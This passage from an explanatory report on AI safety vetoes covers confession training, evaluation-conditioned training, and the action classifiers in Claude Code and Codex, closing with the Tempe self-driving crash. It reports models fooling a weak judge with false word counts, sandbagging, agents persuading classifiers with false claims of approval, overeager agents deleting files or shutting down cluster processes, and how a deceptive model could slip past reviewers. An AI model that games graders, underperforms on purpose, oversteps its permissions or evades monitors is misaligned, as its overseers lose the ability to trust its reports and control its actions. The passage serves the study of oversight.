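Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Manas Joglekar and others tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any points of uncertainty. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can report it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

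In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because that figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of particular lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after them. Although the same judge scored the model's confessions, they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

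*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more on the main task. But if the model can show how it cheated, the judge will probably accept the confession. If the chance of acceptance is above 50%, confessing honestly earns more than trying to trick the judge again.

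This argument is convincing for misconduct that is easy to demonstrate, but weaker for harms that a judge can't detect. Suppose a judge would notice an omission only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of a subtle danger 10% of the time and mark it as wrong. The model would then do better by leaving the danger out. Developers could plant subtle problems and reward the model for reporting them, but they would still be relying on the model to be honest about problems they don't know about.

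Follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues found that training generally made models more likely to admit misconduct. Results appeared to worsen on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of these failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. A veto using such a confession would have information about what the model did but not why. Most failures in the original experiments came from genuine confusion, and honesty training can't correct a mistake that the model doesn't recognise.

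A harm veto could use confessions only if the model reported before it acted and included likely consequences as well as broken instructions. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer honestly only the questions that people think to ask. If the clinic's stated objectives don't include protecting the vaccines, an honest report on those objectives could leave the vaccines out.

A veto also gives the planner an incentive to hide harm. OpenAI's method works by ensuring that a confession never reduces the reward for the main answer, but an admission that leads to a veto stops the planner from completing its task. During training, developers could keep the planner's reward independent of its report by running every plan in a sandbox and rewarding the results. If the planner later learned from real deployments, where admitting harm gets its plans blocked, the incentive would return.

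*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles within the model. The honest reporter is a set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. The paper also cites work on self-report fine-tuning, in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also began to admit hidden objectives.

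Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get good behaviour from imperfect feedback in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then deploy the model with a description of a better evaluator than any it had in training. The clinic might train its planner on reports labelled "the evaluator sees only the temperature display", then ask it for a report addressed to an evaluator who knows the true condition of the vaccines.

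The experiments so far are small. In one, a model was trained on politically slanted articles with labels that identified the slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 65% of cases, compared with 50% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82% before any training on the slanted articles. In the other experiment, models checked simple sums while the training reward favoured agreeing with the user. Labels reduced agreement with wrong answers from 48% to 22% on average, but in three of the nine training runs the model failed to learn the intended behaviour.

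Neither experiment tested whether a model would report hidden knowledge. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is one motivation for the method, but a model given a description of an ideal evaluator could simulate a very thorough person instead of reporting what it knows, as a reporter could in the SmartVault example.

### Harms that no one can check

The researchers can measure honesty in these experiments because they have an independent way of knowing the truth. A veto would also need honest answers about harms that nobody can check independently. Some results are encouraging on this point. Probes trained on easy questions worked on harder ones, and probes trained mostly on contradictions within a conversation also detected false denials of hidden goals.

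However, people could still answer the hard questions and easily describe the secrets, such as a word or a gender. None of the experiments required translating a prediction from concepts that people don't have. The experiments with quirky models also tested whether a probe would copy the model's false output, not whether it would copy a mistaken human belief, so a probe that worked like the human simulator could have passed.

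Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers can't establish that a model believes something it denies without first detecting the belief in some other way, so these tests exclude the best-hidden beliefs. Their models were not trained to evade the detectors, but a planner might be if its reward depended on passing a veto.

The clinic's laboratory results would allow a more demanding test. Developers could train a reporter only on what staff believed, then test it on cases where the results showed that staff were wrong. A human simulator would fail this test. Success would be good evidence that the reporter can be trusted about similar harms, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted about harms no laboratory could detect.

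Until reporters pass such tests, a warning from one should count for more than an all-clear. Suppose a plan has a 3% chance of concealing a serious harm. If a probe performs as well as the one for enterprise customers, catching 94% of cases with 2% false alarms, an all-clear reduces that chance to about 0.2%. If it catches only 5% of cases, with 1% false alarms, an all-clear leaves the chance at about 2.9%. For harms that nobody can check, developers can't tell which of these probes they have.

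## What deployed systems show

Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer, and their makers have had to decide how much of the agent's own account of its actions a safety check should use. Traditionally, the agent asks the developer before each risky command, but people soon stop reading the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second AI model that approves or blocks actions for the developer.

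### What the checkers receive

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in its own project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, regardless of which model is the agent. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the agent's own model may classify the action, but in a separate request with different input. When Claude Code sends that request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, its explanations or the output of earlier commands.

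OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it asks to do something outside those limits, Auto-review passes the request to a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex has since moved to a specialised model.

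The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, relevant commands and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The request can also include a justification from the agent. An early change to the Codex code, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, kept this justification in the request but stopped repeating it as background when the agent tried again.

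Neither checker runs the agent's world model or receives a probability of harm from it. Both companies have built vetoes that are separate from the planner, even where the two use the same underlying model.

### Why the agent's explanation is left out

Trębacz and colleagues separate the approval check from the main agent because the agent is trained to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat the check as an obstacle. Running the check in a separate request also avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models judged actions in their own conversations.

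Anthropic goes further to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for honest mistakes and for "overeager" agents, which try to help but do more than the user would approve. An overeager agent may believe its own justification.

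Anthropic also tested other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the command outputs made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Of the published evidence from coding agents, the first comparison comes closest to directly testing whether a veto should read the planner's account, and the result counts against doing so. However, Anthropic gives no figures for it and added the messages and outputs together, so the outputs may be what made the classifier worse.

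The Codex reviewer reads command outputs despite the risk that they contain prompt injections. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so a reviewer that reads outputs can still stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it. Because those models already resisted the attacks so well, the tests provide little evidence about which checker has the better input.

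### Permission instead of prediction

The clinic's agent could know from an earlier lookup that the main freezer is failing. If it then proposed switching off the backup, a classifier like Anthropic's would receive the command and the instruction to save energy, but not the result of the lookup. It might still block the command, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so a vague request doesn't cover a destructive action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier can block this without predicting who would lose work.

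This makes foresight less necessary, but only for actions the user didn't specify. Suppose the clinic's manager had told the agent to switch off the backup freezer, not knowing that the main one was failing. The command would be authorised, and a warning in the agent's explanation would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that risky actions may get through when missing information about the user's systems hides the danger.

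In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Better predictions from the planner wouldn't have corrected those errors.

### Checking the facts without the agent

A checker can get some of the lost information from a source other than the agent. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload is going to a public or private destination, because code that may be routine to share with a colleague's repository may be a leak if sent to a public one.

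Sometimes the agent has to put the information the classifier needs into the action itself. Anthropic notes that the classifier can't verify what a command would delete if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value appeared only in an earlier output. The classifier blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out the full path. It can then judge the path the command will use without relying on a description of it.

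These additions appear to work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Similarly, a separate OpenAI model that reviews finished code found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code.

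An independent check is also useful when the planner's prediction is wrong but not deceptive. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to point the name of the user's home folder to a temporary one, made a mistake, and deleted the real home folder. The model would probably have predicted that the command would remove some temporary files. Looking up the real path could have exposed the error. In most of these cases, the user had turned off both the sandbox and Auto-review.

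### Missed harms and false alarms

Both companies have published miss rates:

| Checker and test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode: real overeager actions (52) | 17% |
| Auto mode: artificial attempts to leak data (1,000) | 5.7% |
| Auto mode: dangerous commands shown to paid testers (1,053) | 11% |
| Auto-review: artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

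The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is the most realistic figure because those actions came from real sessions, but with only 52 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% covers only some kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues include deletions and tampering with data, although they consider many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

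False alarms are rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. At OpenAI, Auto-review rejected about 0.9% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Since users approve almost everything, some of those rejections may have been correct.

Anthropic achieved its low rate by having the classifier judge suspicious actions twice. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. The same model then reasoned at length about only the flagged actions. This second check cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions the first check had caught.

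Repeated attempts defeated the veto in one of the household tasks described earlier, and both products limit them. After three blocks in a row, auto mode normally returns to asking the user, and Auto-review interrupts the agent. A single false alarm does little damage, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found another way after more than half of the rejections.

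Human review often catches fewer harms than an automated check. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Even a person and a language model tend to miss the same harms, so adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk.

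These rates exclude actions that never reach the checker. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review. Code that an agent writes inside the sandbox can still do harm when somebody runs it weeks later. Anthropic covers part of this gap with a rule against saving certain changes to a project's shared history, such as adding a script that would send out passwords when it runs. The rule applies even if nothing runs the script immediately, but someone had to foresee that type of harm to write the rule.

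Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, so there is little evidence from deployed systems about planners that try to mislead a veto.

The rates also don't measure how often the agent's own account of a risky action was true. OpenAI's confession experiments measured something similar, but for reports written after the model had acted. Without such a figure for proposed actions, nobody can tell how much useful foresight the checkers lose by ignoring the agent. The agent's records are still useful after it has acted. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses Codex logs to work out what the user and the agent intended when security software raises an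 alert.

The developers also choose which results to publish, and a harm that a veto prevents leaves little trace. Anthropic describes three such cases from its own offices. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have stopped other people's training runs. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is encouraging, but a model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

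### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash shows what can happen when an emergency response depends on the planner's predictions. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

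The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it changed the classification it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also assumed that an object classified as "other" was standing still. As a result, it didn't predict that she would move fully into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

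The emergency response relied on the same classifications and path predictions as ordinary driving, so it recognised the emergency no sooner. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. By the end of that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

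Volvo had equipped the car with a separate automatic braking system, which used its own sensors. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

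Volvo's system was far simpler than Uber's software and couldn't have driven the car through the city, but it would probably have saved Herzberg's life because it didn't depend on the planner's mistaken prediction. After the crash, Uber arranged for Volvo's system to stay on while its own software was driving. The clinic's equivalent would be a temperature alarm that works without the agent's model.

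The manufacturer of the braking system ran the simulations. Shared predictions also weren't the only cause of the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and criticised Uber's safety procedures. A single crash also can't establish how often a shared prediction disables an emergency response, or how often a separate system would brake for no reason.
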